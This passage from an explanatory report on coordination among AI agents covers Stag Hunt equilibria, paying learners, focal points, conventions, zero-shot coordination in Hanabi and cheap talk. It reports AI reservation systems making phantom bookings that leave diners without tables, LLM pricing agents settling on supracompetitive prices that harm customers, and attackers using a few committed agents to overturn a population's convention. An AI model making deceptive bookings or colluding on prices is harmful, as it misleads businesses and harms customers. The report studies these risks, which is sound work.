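The prediction also requires mistakes to be similarly likely at both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that players have little reason to experiment when they already get the highest payoff in the game. They prove that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any outcome that is stable without mistakes can become the long-run prediction. For example, if the ten agents make a mistake one time in a hundred at the hare equilibrium but one time in a million at the stag equilibrium, they spend about 97% of their time hunting stag.

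A fixed ratio between the two rates doesn't reverse the result in the limit. If agents always made a hundredth as many mistakes at the stag equilibrium as at the hare equilibrium, they would still settle on hare as both rates went to zero. But developers work with actual rates, not limits, and they can decide how much their agents experiment. An agent that experiments less when its payoffs are high helps keep a good equilibrium in place.

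### Learning without knowing what others want

In the Stag Hunt, best-response learning at least reaches an equilibrium, but in some games a learning process may never reach one. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a process uncoupled if each player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and everyone's behavior, but not on the other players' payoffs. Agents from rival companies would often have to learn this way, because companies have reasons to keep their goals private.

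Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no process in a broad class of smooth, uncoupled ones reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. This is true even for games with only one equilibrium, where agents don't have to choose between equilibria.

One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a ring. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time. Suppose the first player drifts to choosing one action 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. A good learning process should bring it back. But if the third player's payoffs were slightly different, 51% would be the first player's equilibrium share. The first player can't tell these two games apart, because its own payoffs and everyone's behaviour are the same in both. A process that works in the second game must leave the first player at 51%, so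 it does the same in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players. Since no player corrects its own drift, some small departures from the equilibrium grow.

The theorem covers processes that adjust smoothly and respond only to current behaviour. Some uncoupled processes always converge in special classes of games, such as two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, wherever one exists. Learning rules based on regret can reach a looser kind of equilibrium, which a later section explains. But none of these results guarantees that the equilibrium is a good one.

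Even if agents knew everyone's payoffs, an equilibrium could still be hard to compute, mainly in large games. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, note that computing a Nash equilibrium is "PPAD-hard", meaning at least as hard as every problem in a class where a solution always exists but no fast general method of finding it is known. A learning rule that quickly found an equilibrium in every game would also solve all of those problems quickly.

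### Agents that care about their partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether changing what agents maximise could enlarge the basin of the better equilibrium. Their "prosocial" agent maximises (1 − *w*) times its own reward plus *w* times its partner's. With *w* = 0 the agent is selfish, and with *w* = ½ it weights both rewards equally.

A prosocial agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing, but its partner still gets a hare worth 3, which the agent counts as 3*w*. This makes hunting stag less risky. With the payoffs above, the agent hunts stag when its partner's probability of doing so is above 3(1 − *w*)/4. At *w* = ½ this threshold is 37.5%, so an agent that has no idea what its partner will do, and puts the probability at 50%, now hunts stag.

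The following shares assume, as before, very small learning steps and equally likely starting estimates.

| Pair of agents | Starting estimates that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| **Both selfish** | 8% |
| **One selfish, one with *w* = ½** | 31% |
| **Both with *w* = ½** | 78% |

One prosocial agent makes a difference because it keeps hunting stag for longer, which gives its selfish partner time to learn that stag pays.

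Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea in 2017 with reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely after it earns a high reward. For each setting of a simple Stag Hunt, they trained 100 pairs of agents for 2,000 rounds. Selfish pairs often settled for the safe option, especially when the penalty for hunting stag alone was high. More pairs learned to hunt stag when one or both agents were prosocial.

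They then trained small neural networks on three games played on a five-by-five grid. In one, called Harvest, picking a young plant gave an agent 1 point, while picking a mature plant gave both agents 2 points. Waiting for a plant to mature was risky because the other agent might pick it first. Again, making one agent prosocial improved the outcome. That agent's own reward rose too, so even a developer who cares only about that reward could have a reason to make the agent prosocial. The effect was weakest in the grid version of the Stag Hunt.

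A theorem behind these experiments shows that some value of *w* below 1 guarantees the better equilibrium from any starting beliefs, but only if a hare hunter gets more when the other agent hunts stag than when both hunt hare. In the hunt above, a hare hunter gets 3 either way, so only a completely selfless agent, with *w* = 1, would hunt stag whatever it expected the other to do.

Prosocial agents also need partners that can learn, as Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge. Caring about one's partner doesn't solve every selection problem, either. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents with *w* = ½ would value attending either concert together at 2.5. They would have no reason to disagree about which to attend, but they would still have to choose the same one.

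### Paying learners to change course

An outside party can steer agents towards a better equilibrium by paying them, without changing their goals. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stag hunt in which learners from three of four starting points end up at the worse equilibrium. It then shows how payments can lead learners to the better one, while the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

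In the hunt above, the outside party could promise 4 to any agent that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. It would also pay a small bonus to any agent that hunts stag. An agent's payoffs would then be as follows.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4 + bonus | 4 + bonus |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the partner does. The large payment works like insurance that neither agent can claim once both hunt stag, so the outside party then pays only the bonus. The insurance alone would be enough in this hunt, but other games need the bonus to break ties.

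The guarantee applies to "no-regret" learners. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each of *n* agents has a total regret of at most *R*(*T*) after *T* rounds, measured relative to the range of payoffs and payments. Zhang and colleagues define ε = 4*nR*(*T*)/*T* and set the bonus to √ε. Each agent is then paid at most 2√ε per round on average, and the agents play the target equilibrium in all but a fraction √ε of the rounds.

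For many standard learning algorithms, regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so halving these bounds takes 16 times as many rounds. Over one million rounds, two agents with a regret of exactly √*T* play the target in at least 91% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.18. Over 100 million rounds, they play it in at least 97%, and the average payment is at most 0.06. These are worst cases, and actual learners may do better.

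The average payment shrinks, but the total has to keep growing, because Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget works for every length of game. With a fixed budget, agents could stay at the bad equilibrium, leave it only in rounds when the payments make staying unprofitable, and go back when the money runs out. Their regret would still be low enough to count as no-regret learning.

The outside party must also know the agents' payoffs and a limit on their regret, see what they do, and be able to pay as much in one round as the whole game is worth. The target must be an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, unless the outside party can also give the agents advice. In games with several moves, the outside party may see only the moves the agents actually make, not what they would have done otherwise. In that case, no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game.

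The later paper *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* relaxes the need to know the payoffs. The outside party adjusts its payments to keep an agent's total reward as low as possible. The payments eventually cancel out the agent's preferences among its actions, which reveals those preferences. The number of rounds this takes grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is already more than a million for 20 agents with two actions each.

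Two papers present methods for learning agents' preferences while steering the agents, when each agent chooses from a continuous range, such as how much power to use. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) handles noisy measurements, and *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the approach to systems that change over time.

Language-model agents may not meet the no-regret condition. Many agents in Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget experiments took no action, and payments do little to steer an agent that overlooks its incentives.

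Someone must also choose the target equilibrium. The method works for bad equilibria as well as good ones, so a party that profits from the hare equilibrium could pay agents to stay there. In Bach or Stravinsky, whoever controls the payments decides which player gets their preferred outcome.

### Equilibrium selection risk

A new agent can also move others to a different equilibrium without anyone intending it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI development is "solipsistic", meaning that developers treat the world as if it will not react to their system. Once developers deploy a strong optimiser, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, and the whole system may move into the basin of attraction of a worse equilibrium.

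They call the possible loss equilibrium selection risk. Let *W* be a welfare function. If deploying an agent moves the system from the basin of equilibrium *E*₁ to that of *E*₂, the risk is *W*(*E*₁) − *W*(*E*₂), which is positive when the new equilibrium is worse.

Suppose 100 agents all hunt stag, and a company replaces 30 of them with a cautious design that always hunts hare. The new agents do nothing harmful, and each earns its owner a guaranteed 3. But hunting stag with a random partner now earns only about 2.8 on average, so the other 70 agents switch to hare, and everyone's payoff falls from 4 to 3. Withdrawing the new design doesn't undo the damage, because the 70 remaining agents all hunt hare and none of them gains by going back to stag unless more than three-quarters of the others do too.

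Trivedi and colleagues expect real systems to be hard to move back for other reasons too, such as network effects, habit, and infrastructure built around the new pattern. Developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and social norms take months or years to catch up. Small details of a launch, such as its timing and scale, might determine which equilibrium follows.

Their opening example is set on an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to improve their users' chances of getting a table. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms sharply raise prices in response to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though each system does what its designers asked.

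This may not be a problem of equilibrium selection. If phantom bookings help a system's users no matter what its rivals do, honest booking is not an equilibrium, and the systems are in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Charging for unused bookings would then be a better remedy than coordination. The example fits the definition only if honest booking would also have been stable with the same systems. We would need to know the payoffs to tell the two cases apart, and also to calculate the risk before a launch.

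Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperative AI systems only under certain conditions. They are responding to the objection that competition will produce cooperation by itself, because users will abandon systems that cooperate badly, regulators will reject them, or more cooperative rivals will drive them out. For selection to favour cooperation, agents need to meet repeatedly, recognise one another, and be able to build reputations and punish bad behaviour, and selection must work before too much damage accumulates. They argue that AI systems often fail these conditions, because many interactions are anonymous or go through intermediaries, and because a developer can retrain a system or deploy it under another name.

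The Stag Hunt supports part of this reply. In a population of hare hunters, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, so competition would eliminate the kind of agent the population needs more of. But the objection still partly holds where agents have lasting identities and interact often.

Trivedi and colleagues cite recent evidence on both sides. Tonini and Galke (2025) found that competition between groups led language-model agents to cooperate, but the agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with identifiable partners, a setup that meets the conditions for cooperation by design. Fish and colleagues (2026) found that language-model pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level. This outcome was good for the sellers, and it counts as a bad equilibrium only because the welfare function includes the customers, who were not players in the game.

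Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with partners that adapt to them rather than on fixed benchmarks. Such a test could reveal an agent that tips others into a worse equilibrium, but only if the test covers enough starting points. The cautious design in the example above would look harmless if it made up 10 of the 100 agents, because the other 90 would keep hunting stag.

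## Conventions and focal points

Agents need repeated encounters to learn from one another, but a shopper's agent may deal with a particular shop only once and have no way to ask which format it uses. People often coordinate in such cases by using information that isn't in the payoff table, such as what the options are called or what others usually do. Agents can do the same if they all have that information and use it in the same way.

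### Noon at Grand Central

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. Any time and place would work if both people chose the same one, but the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which the American Economic Association describes as a solution that stands out as natural even without prior arrangement.

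Schelling's informal experiments give some idea of how much focal points help. When pairs of people had to name the same side of a coin, 31 out of 44 people said heads. At that rate, two people match about 58% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When groups of three had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order, most people wrote ABC. All three would do so about 55% of the time, whereas three random orders agree only once in 36. Focal points can also settle a conflict. When two people had to divide $100 and would get what they claimed only if their separate claims totaled no more than $100, 36 out of 40 people claimed exactly $50.

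Theorists disagree about how people find focal points. Some think each person predicts what a less sophisticated player would pick and then matches it. Others think people reason as members of a team and ask which rule would serve the team best if everyone followed it. An AI agent that reasons in the first way needs an accurate picture of its partner's habits, while one that reasons in the second way needs a partner that also reasons as a member of the team.

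### Lewis on convention

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how such a choice can become a lasting practice. On his account, for a pattern of behaviour to be a convention, people must follow it whenever a certain kind of situation comes up, expect one another to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be another pattern that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is an example, since driving on the left would also work if everyone did it.

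On this account, a convention doesn't have to be good. Everyone could be using format A even if format B were better for both shoppers and shops, because nobody gains by switching alone. The account assumes that people recognise a new situation as the same kind as earlier ones, which is harder to guarantee for agents built by different companies.

### Orderings, coin tosses and social laws

Computer scientists took up conventions in the 1990s as a way to coordinate robots and programs. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013), first presented in 1996, considers agents that share one goal and have several equally good joint plans.

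In another paper from 1996, Boutilier proposed that agents use a fixed ordering to choose between equally good plans. Suppose two robots must leave a room by different doors. The two best plans are for robot 1 to go left and robot 2 right, or the reverse. If both robots rank plans by robot 1's action first and put left before right, both choose the plan in which robot 1 goes left. They don't need messages or practice, but they must already agree on which of them is robot 1, what the actions are called and which plans are best.

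Agents without a shared ordering can learn a convention by playing repeatedly. In Boutilier's main example, two agents succeed only if both go left or both go right. Each counts how often the other has gone each way and follows the more frequent choice, tossing a coin if the counts are equal. If their first choices match, they repeat them forever. If not, each switches to the other's choice, so they fail again, but now the counts are equal and they toss coins again. This gives them a new 50% chance of matching every two rounds, and on average they fail in two rounds before they settle. Without the coin toss, they could keep failing forever, like two cars that keep crashing because they always switch schedules together.

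Agents learn less reliably when they see only results and not what the others tried to do. If each move goes the wrong way one time in ten, two agents that both try to go left end up together only 82% of the time, and a run of bad luck can push them out of a pattern they had reached. In Boutilier's remedy, each agent uses only results that all the agents can see to calculate how likely each joint plan is to be the one in use, and rules out the unlikely ones. When only one plan remains, the agents treat it as a convention and stop reconsidering.

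In 1995, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz described social laws, which a designer sets in advance. Like traffic rules, these laws forbid certain actions so that each agent can pursue its own goals without getting in the way of others. A useful law has to be strict enough to prevent clashes but loose enough that every agent can still reach its goals, and Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding one is computationally hard in general. The approach also assumes a designer whose rules bind every agent.

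In 1997 they showed how a convention can emerge without such a designer. Agents meet in random pairs, and each switches to a different action if that action has recently earned it more in total than its current one. In simple coordination games with two actions, the population is almost certain to reach a single convention eventually and then keep it. The agents share only a rule for updating, but they need many encounters and don't control which convention they get.

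### Ten levers

Research on zero-shot coordination deals with agents that must work together the first time they meet. Developers train them separately and cannot adjust them once they are paired. In the usual version of the problem, developers may agree on a general training method, but not on a strategy for a particular game or on names for its options.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

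In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. It soon settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 every time. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. The nine levers are interchangeable, so each run settles on one by chance, and two agents from different runs match one time in nine, earning about 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is unique, so two agents can both find it without any labels and earn 0.9. Self-play would not lead them to it, because an agent and its copy earn more by settling on any of the other nine.

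The tenth lever is the right choice only if the partner's developer has followed the same reasoning. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that it earns nothing against an agent trained by self-play, while picking one of the other nine at random earns 0.11 on average. So even developers who have agreed on nothing else must agree that they are preparing their agents for unfamiliar partners.

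Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training method. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways to rename situations, observations and actions without changing the game's rules or rewards. In every practice game, each agent gets its own random renaming from that list. If both agents have learned to pull "lever 3", they usually pull different levers, so they average 0.11. Agents that have learned to pull the 0.9 lever still earn 0.9, because no renaming can swap it with another lever.

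Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and let φ(π₂) be π₂ after renaming by the symmetry φ. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximizes *J*(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play looks for the pair that maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

### Secret meanings in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to rename them without changing the game.

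The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four different network designs, and then paired agents trained with the same method.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Self-play with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

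Plain self-play produced agents that played excellently with their own teammates but were almost useless with other partners. In one pair of agents from different teams, one hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removes such codes because they stop working when the colours are renamed. Training agents to also predict which cards are safe to play or discard helped too, because it encouraged them to act on facts about the cards. That side task is specific to Hanabi, whereas Other-Play can work in any game with known symmetries.

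Other-Play agents also did better with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On identical decks, the Other-Play agent's team scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in three.

Hu and colleagues also tried training agents to respond to less sophisticated players, as in the first account of focal points. This did not produce good cross-play in Hanabi, and it would fail in the lever game too. Any of the nine levers that pay 1 is a best reply to someone who pulls levers at random, so two agents reasoning this way still have to guess which of the nine to pull.

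### Ties that renaming cannot break

Hu and colleagues argued that if every developer uses Other-Play, none can do better by switching to another method. Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that this argument assumes Other-Play has only one best solution. If there are several, separate training runs can arrive at different ones.

Suppose two agents choose between two identical levers twice, and each sees the other's first choice. If they match the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Renaming the levers changes neither rule, so "repeat" and "switch" score equally under Other-Play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches after they match, they will choose different levers the second time.

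Something similar may have happened in Hanabi. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours doesn't change this code, since every colour means the same thing, but an agent from another training run needn't learn it. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, as well as imperfect training, may explain why Other-Play without card prediction lost more than eight points in cross-play.

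They then added a tie-breaking rule that all developers use, and proved that the extended method is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. They did not regard this as a success, because an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is itself a convention that developers must settle in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They proposed a stricter version of the problem, in which developers may share general ideas but not code, parameters or the random numbers that start training.

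### Coding agents meet strangers

By 2026, Hanabi agents could play nearly as well with separately trained agents as with their training partners. But *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents that coordinate well with others trained by the same method can still fail with any other partner. Its experiments paired agents with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows the conventions of a written guide for human players.

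| Hanabi agent | Training partner | Same method, separate run | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| **Self-play with more randomness** | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| **Off-Belief Learning** | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| **Program by Claude Fable 5.1** | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| **Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the guide** | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
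| **Network trained to imitate that program** | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Encouraging agents to keep their choices more random during training let agents from separate runs play together almost perfectly, but they scored only 4.4 with the bot that follows the guide. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed reference strategy, which discourages secret codes. Its agents played well with the bots trained on human games, but barely better than the others with the bot that follows the guide.

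Chirra and colleagues produced the programs in the table differently, by giving a language model the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers. The model could test a draft only by having it play with copies of itself. There were six separate runs, each with differently worded instructions and no access to the others' work. Claude Fable 5.1 turned the written guide into a program that scored nearly as well with the guide's bot as that bot does with itself. A neural network that partly imitated this program during self-play then did well with every kind of partner.

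The approach also set records in two games where earlier methods had struggled. In Overcooked V2, a two-player cooking game, some kitchens require the players to form a convention as they play. In the simpler of these, agents from separate self-play runs averaged −81 points and Other-Play agents averaged −3, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 in separate runs averaged 172. In a version of the card game Yokai that tests memory, pairs of programs written by Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 and pairs of people averaged 5.7. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together, and those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best.

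A gap remained in the larger kitchen of the same type, where programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with themselves but only 120 with programs from other runs. Less capable models did worse overall. The objective developers set also matters. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise the self-play score instead, more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater capability therefore helps models work with unfamiliar partners when that is the goal, but otherwise it can lead to more elaborate private conventions.

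The models might have succeeded because their training data described these games. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and its programs still beat all the earlier methods in them. The programs also worked together in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that models may coordinate partly because they learned similar things from their training data, which would be a shared background like the one that led Schelling's respondents to Grand Central.

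### Do different models find the same things obvious?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this shared background by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things in 12 categories, such as cities, colours and positive numbers. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to give the same answer as an unknown partner, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

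| Pair | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of the same model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **All pairs of the 16 models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models from different makers match more often than people do. Part of this is habit, since they agree 36% of the time even when they don't have to match, but they also shift toward focal points when they do. The number 1 made up about 6% of the models' answers when any number would do and 79% when they had to match. When they should differ, copies of the same model also agree more often, which led to the clashing branch names in Anthropic's swarm.

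A 52% success rate is impressive for open questions but would be poor for a safety procedure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised the match rate by less than two percentage points, which suggests that the models made little use of this information.

Models and people do not always settle on the same focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A mixed group of open-weight models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but worse on the Nottingham ones. When asked to choose the same time of the week as a partner from five options, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given the years 1978,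 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people picked 2000, but models often picked 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

More reasoning did not reliably help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Telling models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham worked much better: nearly all of them then chose Saturday night. But this requires an agent to know which group's idea of the obvious choice to use, and an agent dealing with a stranger may not know that.

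### Conventions that nobody planned

Large groups of agents can also develop conventions through repeated encounters, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz's simple agents did. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

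At first, agents rarely matched. Then one letter spread, and by about the 15th population-wide round nearly every agent was using it. This happened with three of the four models tested, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters reached agreement at a similar speed, though the speed varied more with 26 letters.

The letters were equally good, but some won much more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A because individual agents already preferred it. Groups could also develop a bias that their agents did not have at the start. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third encounter, they picked it 56% of the time.

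The difference came from how agents responded to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this add up as agents meet others who have already moved towards M. A developer who tested a single agent without any history would find no bias.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a settled convention could be overturned. They added committed agents, which always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest share that could convert everyone else. For one model it was 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48. For another it was 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

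In the Stag Hunt, payoffs determine how many agents must switch before the rest follow. Here both letters have the same payoff, so the wide range comes from the models' own biases. The experiments tested older models one at a time, on conventions with no practical consequences, so the exact thresholds may not apply to agents in use today. The experiments still show that an attacker who controls a few agents could sometimes change what a whole population does, and that developers cannot assume a safe threshold such as 25%.

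### When a convention is enough

A convention works best when all the parties want the same thing and recognise that the convention applies. For example, two agents that both know the standard order for writing dates don't need to negotiate one. Standards bodies, which a later section discusses, are responsible for writing such rules down and getting companies to adopt them.

Even a sensible rule can fail if agents describe the situation differently. In the guessing game where one player signals an animal with a light, some models paired the options in order, with cat before dog and on before off, so "cat" went with "on". Others read off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, so "cat" went with "off". Hayler and colleagues point out that alphabetical order also depends on the language, since cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Agents that read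 the same website in two languages could follow the same rule and still make different choices.

Agents can also disagree about which feature of a situation matters. Hayler and colleagues tested a game in which one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Either choice would work if every program made it, but programs written by Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher-paying lever, while those written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

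Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers give their agents a short shared text on how to coordinate. Their version tells agents to avoid signals whose meanings could just as well be reversed and divisions of roles that could just as well be swapped. With this text, failures became less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it made agents too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention by watching each other. A shared principle is easier to agree on than a convention for every case, but developers still have to adopt the same principle.

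Players with conflicting interests can still follow a convention. In one of Aharon and colleagues' games, two players separately decide who gets each of several disks on a board, and both lose points over any disk on which they disagree. An open-weight model from OpenAI, paired with recorded moves by students, did about as well as a program that gives each disk to the nearest player. Both sides could follow that rule, even though each had an interest in getting more disks. Such a rule is harder to sustain if it always favours the same side. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, several rules of fairness stand out, and each player has a reason to see the one it prefers as the most obvious.

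The easiest convention for agents to find may not be the best one. In the lever game, agents give up a tenth of the reward by playing safe, and in the game with the light they give up half. These losses are small compared with the loss from a mismatch, but they recur every time the agents meet, and no agent can avoid them by changing only its own behaviour.

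## Messages, commitments and readable code

Conventions help agents that cannot talk, but many AI agents can exchange messages before they act. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talking usually works better than relying on a focal point, because focal points rarely suit the situation. In its example, two friends want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If they cannot talk, they may both go to the station because it stands out, and each get a payoff of 1. If one of them says "I'm off to Eatery 2", they both go there and each get 3.

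Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin reject both the argument that such messages are worthless because nothing stops the speaker from lying and the assumption that players who can talk will reach a good equilibrium.

### When an announcement is believable

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for an announcement. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

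In the format game, the message "I will use A" from the shopper's agent passes both tests. If the shop's agent believes the message, it will use A, and the shopper's agent then does best to use A too. A shopper's agent that planned to use B would gain nothing by saying A, since the sale would fail. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. The speaker does better by defecting even if the listener believes the message, and it wants the listener to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself.

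In Bach or Stravinsky, "I'm going to Bach" also passes both tests. If only the row player can speak, the two meet at Bach, with payoffs of 3 and 2. But if both speak at once, each has a reason to name its own favourite, and conflicting announcements don't help them coordinate.

Suppose the players go together if their announcements match and otherwise fall back on the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 1.2 to each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each names its own favourite with probability 9/13, or about 69%. They then meet 70% of the time, compared with 48% without announcements, and each expects 1.75. A second round of announcements raises this to 1.96, and further rounds bring it closer to 2, the payoff from letting the other player choose. Farrell and Rabin cite a more general result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, no player should expect less than it would get in the other's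 favourite equilibrium.

Even a believable message works only if the listener takes it seriously. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to choose its words carefully. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language. People start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Agents from different developers can rely on talk only if they do the same.

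### Aumann's objection

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk may be useless in some Stag Hunts. In his example, a hare hunter does slightly better when the other player hunts stag, because nobody else is chasing the hares.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing here, since a speaker who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. But it is not self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to hunt hare also wants the listener to hunt stag, which raises the speaker's payoff from 7 to 8. Both kinds of speaker would say the same thing, so Aumann concluded that the listener learns nothing from the message.

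Farrell replied that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker has already chosen an action before sending the message. But if the speaker chooses afterwards, the message may change the choice, because a speaker who expects to be believed has good reason to hunt stag.

Aumann's objection is weaker in the Stag Hunt of earlier sections, where a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Two companies' agents that promise to check their messages for tampering could be in either kind of game. If an agent that skips the check still benefits a little when its partner runs it, Aumann's objection applies to its promise.

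### Stag Hunts in the laboratory

Economists have tested the objection by having people play Stag Hunts against a series of strangers. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues) used a game in which hunting hare earns the same whatever the other player does. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared a game of that kind with one that has Aumann's structure. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) used Aumann's structure, with one player sending written messages, and also reports Cooper and colleagues' figures. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) tested what happens when only one player gains from hunting stag. The table shows how often both players hunted stag.

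| | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooper and colleagues: hare pays the same either way** | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| **Clark and colleagues: hare pays the same either way** | 2% | – | 70% |
| **Clark and colleagues: Aumann's structure** | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| **Charness: Aumann's structure** | 16% | 86% | – |
| **Agranov: both players gain from stag** | 20% | 90% | 51% |
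| **Agranov: only one player gains from stag** | 2% | 27% | 28% |

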